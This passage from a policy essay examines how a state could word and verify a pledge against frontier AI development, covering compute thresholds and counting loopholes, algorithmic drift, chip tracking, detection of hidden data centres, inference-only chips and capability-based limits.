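The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models regularly outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model without training it further. Hooker concluded that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. In the same year, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defended compute as the best available first filter, because it correlates with capability, can be measured early and can be checked by outsiders. They did not think a government should use compute alone to decide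 what a developer must do.

The Apertus models support Hooker's point about individual cases. Apertus 70B took more compute than DeepSeek-R1, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the next version, that fully open models such as theirs still trail models released with only their weights. A limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited Apertus 70B and allowed DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model. Compute can be a poor guide to capability even within one family. By the formula, the larger Apertus 1.5 model took nearly eight times as much compute as the smaller. The team found that it did little better on most image tests and scored lower on a set of very hard translations (0.66% against 1.32%), though it handled long documents better.

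Training compute is still a useful measure if the models that worry negotiators take a hundred times more of it than the limit allows, because an occasional fivefold error then hardly matters. Such errors matter a great deal when many similar models fall just above and below the limit. That is roughly the case at 10^24 FLOP, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it as of mid-2025.

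Heim and Koessler's defence also doesn't justify a flat prohibition. A developer wrongly caught by a filter gets a closer look and then carries on. As a limited substitute for that closer look, the MIRI draft lets its technical body authorise exceptions, even for runs above 10^24, for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. A national language model like Apertus might qualify as one of those other activities, but the United States or China could veto the exception.

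### What goes into the total

Two honest governments can arrive at different totals for the same model if the treaty doesn't say how to count.

**Number format.** Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, on 8-bit ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried the 8-bit format partway through training the smaller Apertus model. The chips processed 26% more tokens per second, but after 300 billion tokens the model's errors grew, and the team went back to its earlier settings. The 8-bit format saved time without changing the number of operations per token. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, developers could switch formats and do twice as many operations under the same limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. But they count only floating-point operations,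 and some formats use integers. California's law is safer because it covers "integer or floating-point operations".

**Training stages.** The straightforward approach is to count every stage, as *EngGPT2* does. It adds up the compute for pre-training, post-training, and two stages that taught the model to handle longer texts, then compares the total with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Post-training was only 0.6% of the total, so leaving it out would have made little difference. But EngGPT2 is one small model, and a developer that used far more compute for post-training could exploit a clause that counted only pre-training.

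The Apertus team abandoned a stretch of 8-bit training that used about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and none of it survives in the finished model. That amount is above the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. A treaty could count all the compute a project uses or only the compute that shaped the final weights. Counting all of it is easier to check, because the chips run whether or not the work is kept. Scher and colleagues lean towards this approach, defining a training run to include large trial runs that search for good settings.

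The MIRI draft defines a training run as a computational process, so a run split between two data centres still counts as one. Runs split between states are harder to handle. If two states each contribute 9 × 10^23 FLOP to a joint model and count only the operations on their own soil, both stay below 10^24, even though the model took 1.8 × 10^24. The treaty would have to count the full amount against every state that takes part.

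**Successive runs.** This is the gap that matters most, and the Apertus team has supplied a real example. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues took the finished models and continued their pre-training, on about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger and 4 trillion for the smaller. By the formula:

| | First version | Continued pre-training | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^23 |
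| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

Each upgrade on its own is below the 10^24 limit, even for the model whose total is seven times the limit. The smaller model's total is so close to the limit that the counting method could determine whether the model exceeds it. If a detailed count came out 7% higher than the formula's estimate, as it did for the larger model in the first version, the total would be 9.8 × 10^23, not including any of the later post-training.

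Scher and colleagues describe the limit in the MIRI draft as one on total training FLOP, but Articles II and IV apply it to "any training run" and contain no rule for adding runs together. This matters little for models that existed before the agreement, because the draft treats all further training of them as post-training, which has its own, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Both Apertus upgrades would exceed that limit. For models trained under the agreement, however, a literal reading would allow a developer to pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and follow this with any number of post-training runs, each just under 10^23 FLOP, so that ten of them would roughly double the total.

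A state that objected could argue that a planned series is really one process. It would also have some help from the approval system, since every run above 10^22 needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse the next instalment. Below 10^22 nobody has to ask. A hundred runs of that size would reach the limit, and the text gives inspectors no running total to object to. This looks like an oversight in the drafting, and it is easy to repair. California already adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the compute of the original run. A pledge could use a definition like this:

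> Training compute means every arithmetic operation, in any number format, that anyone has performed anywhere to set or change the weights of the model, or of any earlier model from which those weights are derived.

The last words are there because developers sometimes change a model's form. In "upcycling", for example, they turn an ordinary finished model into a mixture of experts and train it further. The result has a new design and perhaps a new name, but it starts from the old weights.

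Taken literally, a definition that counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors prohibits all fine-tuning of large open models. A Swiss hospital that fine-tuned Apertus 70B for an afternoon would breach a 10^24 limit with its first operation, because the model's total is already more than 6 × 10^24. Drafters who want to permit such fine-tuning need a separate allowance for post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft.

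### Computation that falls outside the count

No version of this definition covers inference. This omission matters because inference also affects a model's ability. Many models now give better answers when they can first write out a long chain of reasoning, which they do during inference.

Apertus 1.5 makes the effect unusually easy to see, because users can turn its "thinking" mode on or off without changing the model's weights. Xu and colleagues report that thinking mode raised the 8-billion-weight model's mathematics results by up to 20 points. Its score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, rose from 39.8% to 52.2%. More computation doesn't always help, though, and the score on ChartQA, which asks about charts, fell from 78.7% to 66.0%. The comparison is also imperfect, because the team allowed twice as many tokens per answer in thinking mode on the image tests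 and had trained the model to reason in this way. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training compute, which the treaty would count. Still, a user who turns the setting on gets noticeably better mathematics results without adding to the model's training total.

This small model uses about 16 billion FLOP per token, so an answer that used the full thinking allowance of 32,768 tokens would take about 5 × 10^14 FLOP. A renouncing state that used 10^24 FLOP for inference, as much as the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run, could generate over 60 trillion tokens, roughly four times the amount of text Apertus was trained on. It could do this every month without approaching the limit.

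Developers can also use some of that output for training. To teach Apertus 1.5 which answers people prefer, the team had a pool of models write responses and another model judge them. The compute those models used helped shape the final weights, but the formula leaves it out. Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count compute used to generate text, because a model must generate attempts before the software can reward them. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as training, which suggests that the attempts count, though the wording could make this explicit. The draft has no similar provision for text that a developer generates beforehand and then trains on.

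Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference out because they judged, in August 2025, that existing models weren't capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer, and that controlling it would require more invasive monitoring. They also warned that rules on training are no longer enough once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. A limit on training compute therefore works best if states adopt it before such a model exists. The longer they wait, the weaker the August 2025 judgment becomes as a reason to exempt inference.

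### How a fixed limit drifts

Suppose that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of f every year. After t years, a run at a fixed limit X produces a model that would take this much compute today:

X × f^t

With f = 3 and t = 3, the factor is 27, so a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP yields the capability that now takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation gives how far the limit would have to fall to keep the permitted capability constant. The last column follows MIRI in assuming that 16 H100 chips, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days for 10^24 FLOP.

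| Compute needed falls each year by | After three years, a 10^24 run matches, in today's terms | Limit that would hold capability steady | Time to reach that limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours |

At a rate of 3, a state that kept its promise to stay below 10^24 would within three years be training models that Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit today. At a rate of 16, it would by then have passed even the limits of Miotti and Aguirre.

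The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Over three years, that range gives a drift of between sixfold and 150-fold. Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predict text, so their estimate is weak evidence about gains from the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in its post that more recent data suggest a much faster trend, but it gives no number. The rows for 6 and 16 show what a faster trend would mean, but they have less evidence behind them than the row for 3.

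Progress can also jump in ways that an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because a steady trend would give governments time to react.

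### Fixed, falling or tied to the frontier

A drafter can fix X at one number, lower it on a schedule, or tie it to the largest training runs elsewhere in the world, for example at one-hundredth of the biggest known run. The table compares these options, assuming that all three start at 10^24 and that algorithms improve threefold a year. It also assumes that the compute used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

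| Limit | After three years | Permitted capability, in today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 |
| One-hundredth of the frontier | 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 to 3.4 × 10^27 |

A limit tied to the frontier keeps the state the same distance behind the leaders, which may be all the leaders want, but it eventually permits the models that the state renounced. It would also depend on numbers that companies don't disclose. Scher and colleagues could make confident estimates from public data for only some of the models they plotted. If the leading countries also stopped developing frontier AI, the frontier would stop moving and the limit would become fixed.

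A falling limit best fits the purpose of a non-development pledge, but it is the hardest to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more people become able to commit one, and hidden facilities become harder to find. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years the 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in less than a month. If it fell by a factor of 16 each year, they could reach it in an afternoon. A commenter on the MIRI post thought that superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, and argued that the plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit that low because no government could do it.

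The schedule could also be wrong. If the treaty assumes yearly progress by a factor of 3 and the true factor is 6, permitted capability still grows eightfold in three years. If progress slows, because research restrictions work or the easy improvements run out, the limit will keep falling and prohibit models that pose no threat.

A fixed limit is easy to remember and doesn't have to be renegotiated. But most drafters who choose one intend to revise it, so it matters what happens when the parties can't agree on a revision. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. If they deadlock, the limit stays where it was and in effect becomes looser over time. Under a schedule, the limit keeps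 falling unless the parties agree to halt it. That default seems safer for a pledge meant to last decades, provided the fall is modest and the parties review the rate against new measurements.

A schedule would also need a rule for models that already exist. Suppose a ministry lawfully trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year, and a year later the limit is 3.3 × 10^23. If the treaty counts the compute used to train earlier versions of a model, the ministry couldn't update its model with even one day's news without breaching the treaty, although it could keep using the old version indefinitely. The treaty could instead hold each model to the limit that applied when its first run began, with a small allowance for updates. But every state would then have a reason to start as many large runs as it could before the next reduction.

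## Checking a compute limit: chips, clusters and hidden sites

A finished model contains no record of how much compute its developer used, and an inspector who had to guess the amount of training data could easily misjudge whether the model exceeded a limit. Chips are easier to check, since a large training run uses thousands of them for weeks. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), plans for a halt generally rely on limiting access to large quantities of AI chips or on monitoring their use.

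Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors must therefore monitor known sites, track new chips into those sites, and find undeclared chips. The eight proposals they reviewed focus mostly on known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think success depends on finding hidden sites, because otherwise inspectors see only the computing power that states choose to show them.

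### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

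The chipmaking machines would be hard to smuggle. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, report that one of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A lower compute limit doesn't make tracking much harder, although a thief would need to steal fewer chips to exceed it. If the limit fell far enough, a secret factory making cruder chips might become worthwhile. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

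These checks depend on the chip supply chain staying concentrated. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China has probably come closest to a fully domestic supply chain but is still a long way off. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

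A register of chips also doesn't show who is using them. The Korea Times reports that after Washington stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering high-end chips through foreign affiliates in 2023, many of them rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government said that data centres would need an American licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. A renouncing state would have the same problem, because foreigners could train a model in its data centres and its own companies could train one abroad. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, would require computing providers to identify their customers.

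### Finding chips that nobody declared

Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it couldn't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Identifying a chip's owner doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

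The clearest sign of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small looks unusual in a satellite photograph.

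Smaller sites lack this distinguishing mark. An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside, and the state can refuse them entry to its airspace.

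Electricity records have a similar problem. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could probably visit every customer drawing more than 10 megawatts in a small renouncing state, which makes its pledge easier to check than a superpower's, but even a small state has too many customers above 0.1 megawatts for inspectors to visit them all.

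Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The figure comes from a single study using public information, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a researcher with public photographs.

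A state trying to hide a site can generate its own electricity and keep the training network off the internet, which leaves eavesdroppers nothing to intercept. It can also build underground, where seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment, but only if they are already nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis especially uncertain.

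People and paperwork may be more useful than satellites here. A large site needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Fithian also told Nautilus that expensive computer equipment leaves a long paper trail, partly because companies declare their purchases to get tax relief. That would help a government catch a company breaking the rules, but it would help other countries much less if the government itself were cheating, because the tax office works for that government.

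### How quickly a cluster can break the limit

The time a cluster needs to reach a compute limit is

t = X / (n × s × u)

where X is the limit in FLOP, n is the number of H100-equivalents, s is the speed of one of them (989 trillion FLOP per second), and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. The table uses 40%, somewhat better than the Apertus team's one-third. At 40%, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

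| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a state could break its pledge in ten months with 100 chips in a shipping container. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find could do it in three days, before anyone had time to react. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, the same site would need eight years, and breaking the pledge in ten months would take 100,000 chips. A low limit covers more of the conduct that worries people, but inspectors are far less likely to detect a breach.

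The formula also gives the lowest limit that satellites could help to enforce. In one year, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the limit is lower than that, a state could exceed it within a year using a site too small for satellites to find reliably. If the state can hide 100,000 chips, the number rises to 1.2 × 10^27, above every limit in the proposals. Enforcing even the loosest limits therefore requires other evidence, such as chip records or informers.

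A high limit is easier to verify, but *AI breakout time*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a reason against choosing one. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. The essay argues that getting from 80% of the way to a dangerous AI capability to 100% will take less time than getting from 60% to 80%, because existing models already help researchers build the next ones. A state that had lawfully trained models up to a high limit would be closer to a dangerous capability and would also have better tools for getting there.

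Some proposals would limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second and that Aguirre would prohibit those above 10^20. At 16-bit precision, these caps correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take eight years on a cluster at Miotti's cap and ten months on one at Aguirre's. Miotti's proposal would also require licences for clusters starting at about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's for those starting at about 1,000.

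A limit on computing speed suits inspectors because a state breaches it as soon as it installs too many chips. Inspectors don't have to establish what the chips computed, and they can object before a training run has finished. But the limit also prohibits large clusters used only for weather forecasting or for running existing models.

### The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would set a much lower limit, prohibiting any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also caps accelerator memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which is what 16 H100s have at 80 gigabytes each. The full 2.1-terabyte file of Mistral Large 4 wouldn't fit in the memory of an unmonitored cluster, but the 610-gigabyte compressed version would, so the owner could run that version without inspectors. Retraining all the weights in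 the usual way takes several times more memory than running the model, because the computer also has to store corrections for each weight.

At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shorter figure of 730 days corresponds to the chips' full 16-bit speed. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, so a developer using that format could finish in about 730 days at half the chips' top 8-bit speed. Either way, the owner of a lawful unmonitored cluster would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and in that time the parties could lower the limit or somebody might report the project.

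The 16-chip line leaves a much smaller margin for the draft's other limits than for its main prohibition on training. At 40% utilization, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to get approval begins, in 18 days. They reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training existing models, in about six months. Somebody with a legal cluster could therefore secretly break either rule, and inspectors would have no right to visit the site.

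Finding an illegal cluster slightly above the line would be very difficult. Twenty H100s draw roughly as much power as a few electric ovens, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about one kilowatt per chip. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for chips using sales records, mandatory reports, tip-offs and inspections of suspicious buildings. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged doubts about whether some of the draft's verification methods are feasible. Eichengreen and colleagues are more confident about verification in general, but they concede in Mint that it may be impossible to detect somebody training a small model on a single computer.

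A compute limit may be worth having even if inspectors can't fully enforce it. If police find 40 chips in a warehouse, possessing them is already a breach, and nobody has to prove what the owner trained on them. If nobody finds them, the 40 chips would still need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need only a month, but its owner would have to obtain them all without leaving evidence. The limit mainly forces a cheater to choose between working slowly and taking a bigger risk of discovery.

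The word "cluster" also needs a careful definition. Developers can spread a training run over several sites connected by a network, usually with some loss of efficiency. *The Closing Window* lists such distributed training among the developments that could weaken compute thresholds. If a treaty counted the chips in each building separately, linked sites could each stay within the limit and jointly exceed it. Drafters can close this loophole by counting all chips that work on the same task, wherever they are. Jointly exceeding the limit would then be a breach, but inspectors would have to look for even smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose analysis covers only specialised AI chips, warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could eventually make consumer graphics cards useful for distributed training too.

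### What the chips at a declared site are doing

If inspectors can enter a site, they can always fall back on switching off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known sites a solvable problem for this reason. An operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point, and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. Every other check exists so that hospitals, companies and researchers can keep using the chips.

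Human inspection requires the least new technology. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that inspectors could probably verify compliance with even detailed rules, such as limits on post-training, using the companies' existing monitoring systems. However, rival countries' inspectors would see nearly everything the companies do. A renouncing state may have no frontier company to inspect, but its universities and data-centre operators would have their own reasons to object to inspection.

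Rerunning declared work would reveal less. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and commits to a record of the data and settings used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the calculation on a trusted computer and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the stretches and the inspector reruns 30, the chance of choosing at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Rerunning is a good test of whether the declared work is real, but it doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

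Inspectors therefore also need to know what the chips do the rest of the time. They can measure a site's power use and the traffic between its chips without relying on the chips' own reports. During training, chips usually exchange weight updates constantly, whereas many inference jobs need little communication between servers. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the run generating text, as it does in inference. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether outside measurements can cover every type of chip.

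Chip designers could build checks into the hardware. A chip might report its activity in a form its owner can't forge, or stop working unless its licence is renewed periodically. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a review that found most of the mechanisms for enforcing limits are still policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes only a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

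David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He describes himself as a non-expert who relied heavily on AI for his research, but Fithian also told Nautilus that the tools were still in development. David expects that if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The state of the tools therefore affects how much a state would give up by pledging, as well as how reliable its pledge would be.

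Checking that a site does no training is probably easier than checking that its training stays below a certain number of FLOP. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two ways to verify that a site only runs inference on permitted models. Inspectors could recompute a sample of the answers, or they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents. Lui warns against putting all the effort into inference-only verification. A FLOP limit would let some training continue, whereas an inference-only rule would prevent a state from training a model like Apertus or fine-tuning one for its hospitals, even if its pledge allowed both.

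Even with good checks at declared sites, a state could get around a compute limit by combining those sites with hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state could do prohibited research on a small secret cluster and later use the results in large-scale training on monitored chips. Inspectors might catch the large training run, but chip monitoring could not stop research on chips they hadn't found. If both the research and the training took place at secret sites, inspectors would see neither.

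### Giving up the chips that can train

A state could instead renounce the hardware. The clause might say:

> The state will not make, import or hold chips capable of training AI models, except at sites open to inspectors.

In early October 2026 a working paper by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a worldwide version of this. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. For about ten years, the United States and China would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, and manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead. These are designed for the operations needed to run a model and restrict some of those needed to train one. Manufacturers could also build them to run only models that had passed agreed safety tests.

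The most restrictive kind of chip has a single model's design and weights permanently built into its circuits. Taalas already makes one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and claims that it produces up to 17,000 tokens per second. AMD, a large chipmaker, bought Taalas in August 2026, according to the references in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). Such chips currently lose value quickly because better models keep appearing, but Eichengreen and colleagues argue in Mint that a pause in frontier training would make them a better investment.

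Limiting a state to inference-only chips would make its pledge easier to check. Inspectors could identify a chip by its design and wouldn't have to monitor its work around the clock. The limit would also reduce the risk from sudden withdrawal, since the state would have to find new hardware before it could begin a frontier training run. That could take years if other countries controlled the supply.

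Existing chips are the main difficulty. Mint proposes retiring them gradually, but until they are gone inspectors would need all the checks described above. Mint acknowledges that a pause might not last unless governments first took a sufficiently complete census of these chips. A million missing H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

Their confidence also depends on how large a violation they are trying to prevent. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and Eichengreen and colleagues argue that going well beyond it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That would be very difficult to disguise as ordinary inference. But this difficulty is little evidence that anyone could enforce a limit of 10^24, which a hundred chips can reach in ten months.

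"Capable of training" would also be hard to define. The researchers claim only that inference-only chips would be impractical for training new frontier models. A developer might still be able to train slowly and wastefully on some designs, and better algorithms would make the waste matter less. A chip with fixed weights leaves less room for this, but it also prevents the owner from updating the model or adapting it to a local language. Mint suggests keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared and transparent work. A renouncing state could perhaps adapt a national language model there if the preserve's governing body approved.

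## Setting a limit on what a model can do

States care about chips and FLOP only because large training runs tend to produce capable models. A state could instead pledge not to develop a model that can do certain things, whether those abilities come from a huge training run, a better algorithm or well-chosen data. Such a limit wouldn't loosen as algorithms improve, and it wouldn't prohibit Apertus 70B while permitting the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

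Recent progress makes a capability limit more attractive. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, and that gains like this came largely without larger training runs. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR found that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, so an inspector watching only the company's training compute would have missed the change. METR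 attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

A drafter can word a capability limit in three ways.

| The state will not develop a model that | To show a breach, an inspector must |
|---|---|
| can automate AI research (or has another named ability) | decide how much help counts as automation, then measure it |
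| scores above Y on an agreed index | run the agreed tests under agreed conditions |
| is less than M months behind the best existing model | know what the best existing model is |

Two sets of proposals from 2026 are useful for all of them. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, then each worked out what that could mean. Both wrote mainly about American regulation, and neither drafted a pledge for another state to sign.

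### Naming an ability

Both proposals concern the ability to automate AI research, because a model with this ability could help build its successor. IFP suggests an "if-then" rule. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP leaves open what the thresholds should measure, for instance the speed of the research or the kind of capability it is meant to produce.

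It is hard to define how much automation of AI research a pledge should rule out. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. A pledge with that definition would cover a student whose programming software completes a line of code. A pledge against full automation would allow too much, since a model could do most of the work on its successor without a breach. An American bill, quoted in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, falls between the two. It would require companies to report internal models that have shown, unprompted, the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. "Materially" is precise enough for a reporting duty, because a company in doubt can report the model anyway. In a pledge, two governments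 would have to agree on what the word means before they could agree on whether there was a breach.

Estimates of how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic vary widely. In its document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's overall estimate was about 2, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3. Employees answering informal polls thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic promised to publish its view within weeks. The company had written the threshold itself and held all the data, yet it still wasn't obvious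 to outsiders whether it had crossed it.

How much a model speeds up research also depends on who uses it. Weights that double the pace of research at a company with large clusters and many engineers would barely speed it up at a ministry with neither. A clause therefore has to specify whose research counts. The safest choice is to count research by any competent developer, since the ministry could send a copy of the weights to one.

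Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect real automation. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. An auditor could calculate this share from a company's accounts, but it describes the company rather than a model, which is what the pledge covers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as a single recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view.

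### Setting a score

A numerical limit would avoid the argument about what "materially" means. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures proposal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggests measuring frontier models with a single metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The proposal would use the metric to monitor and adjust other rules, and does not propose banning models above a certain score.

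A statistician can build an index of this kind by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale, and assuming that the share of questions the model gets right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

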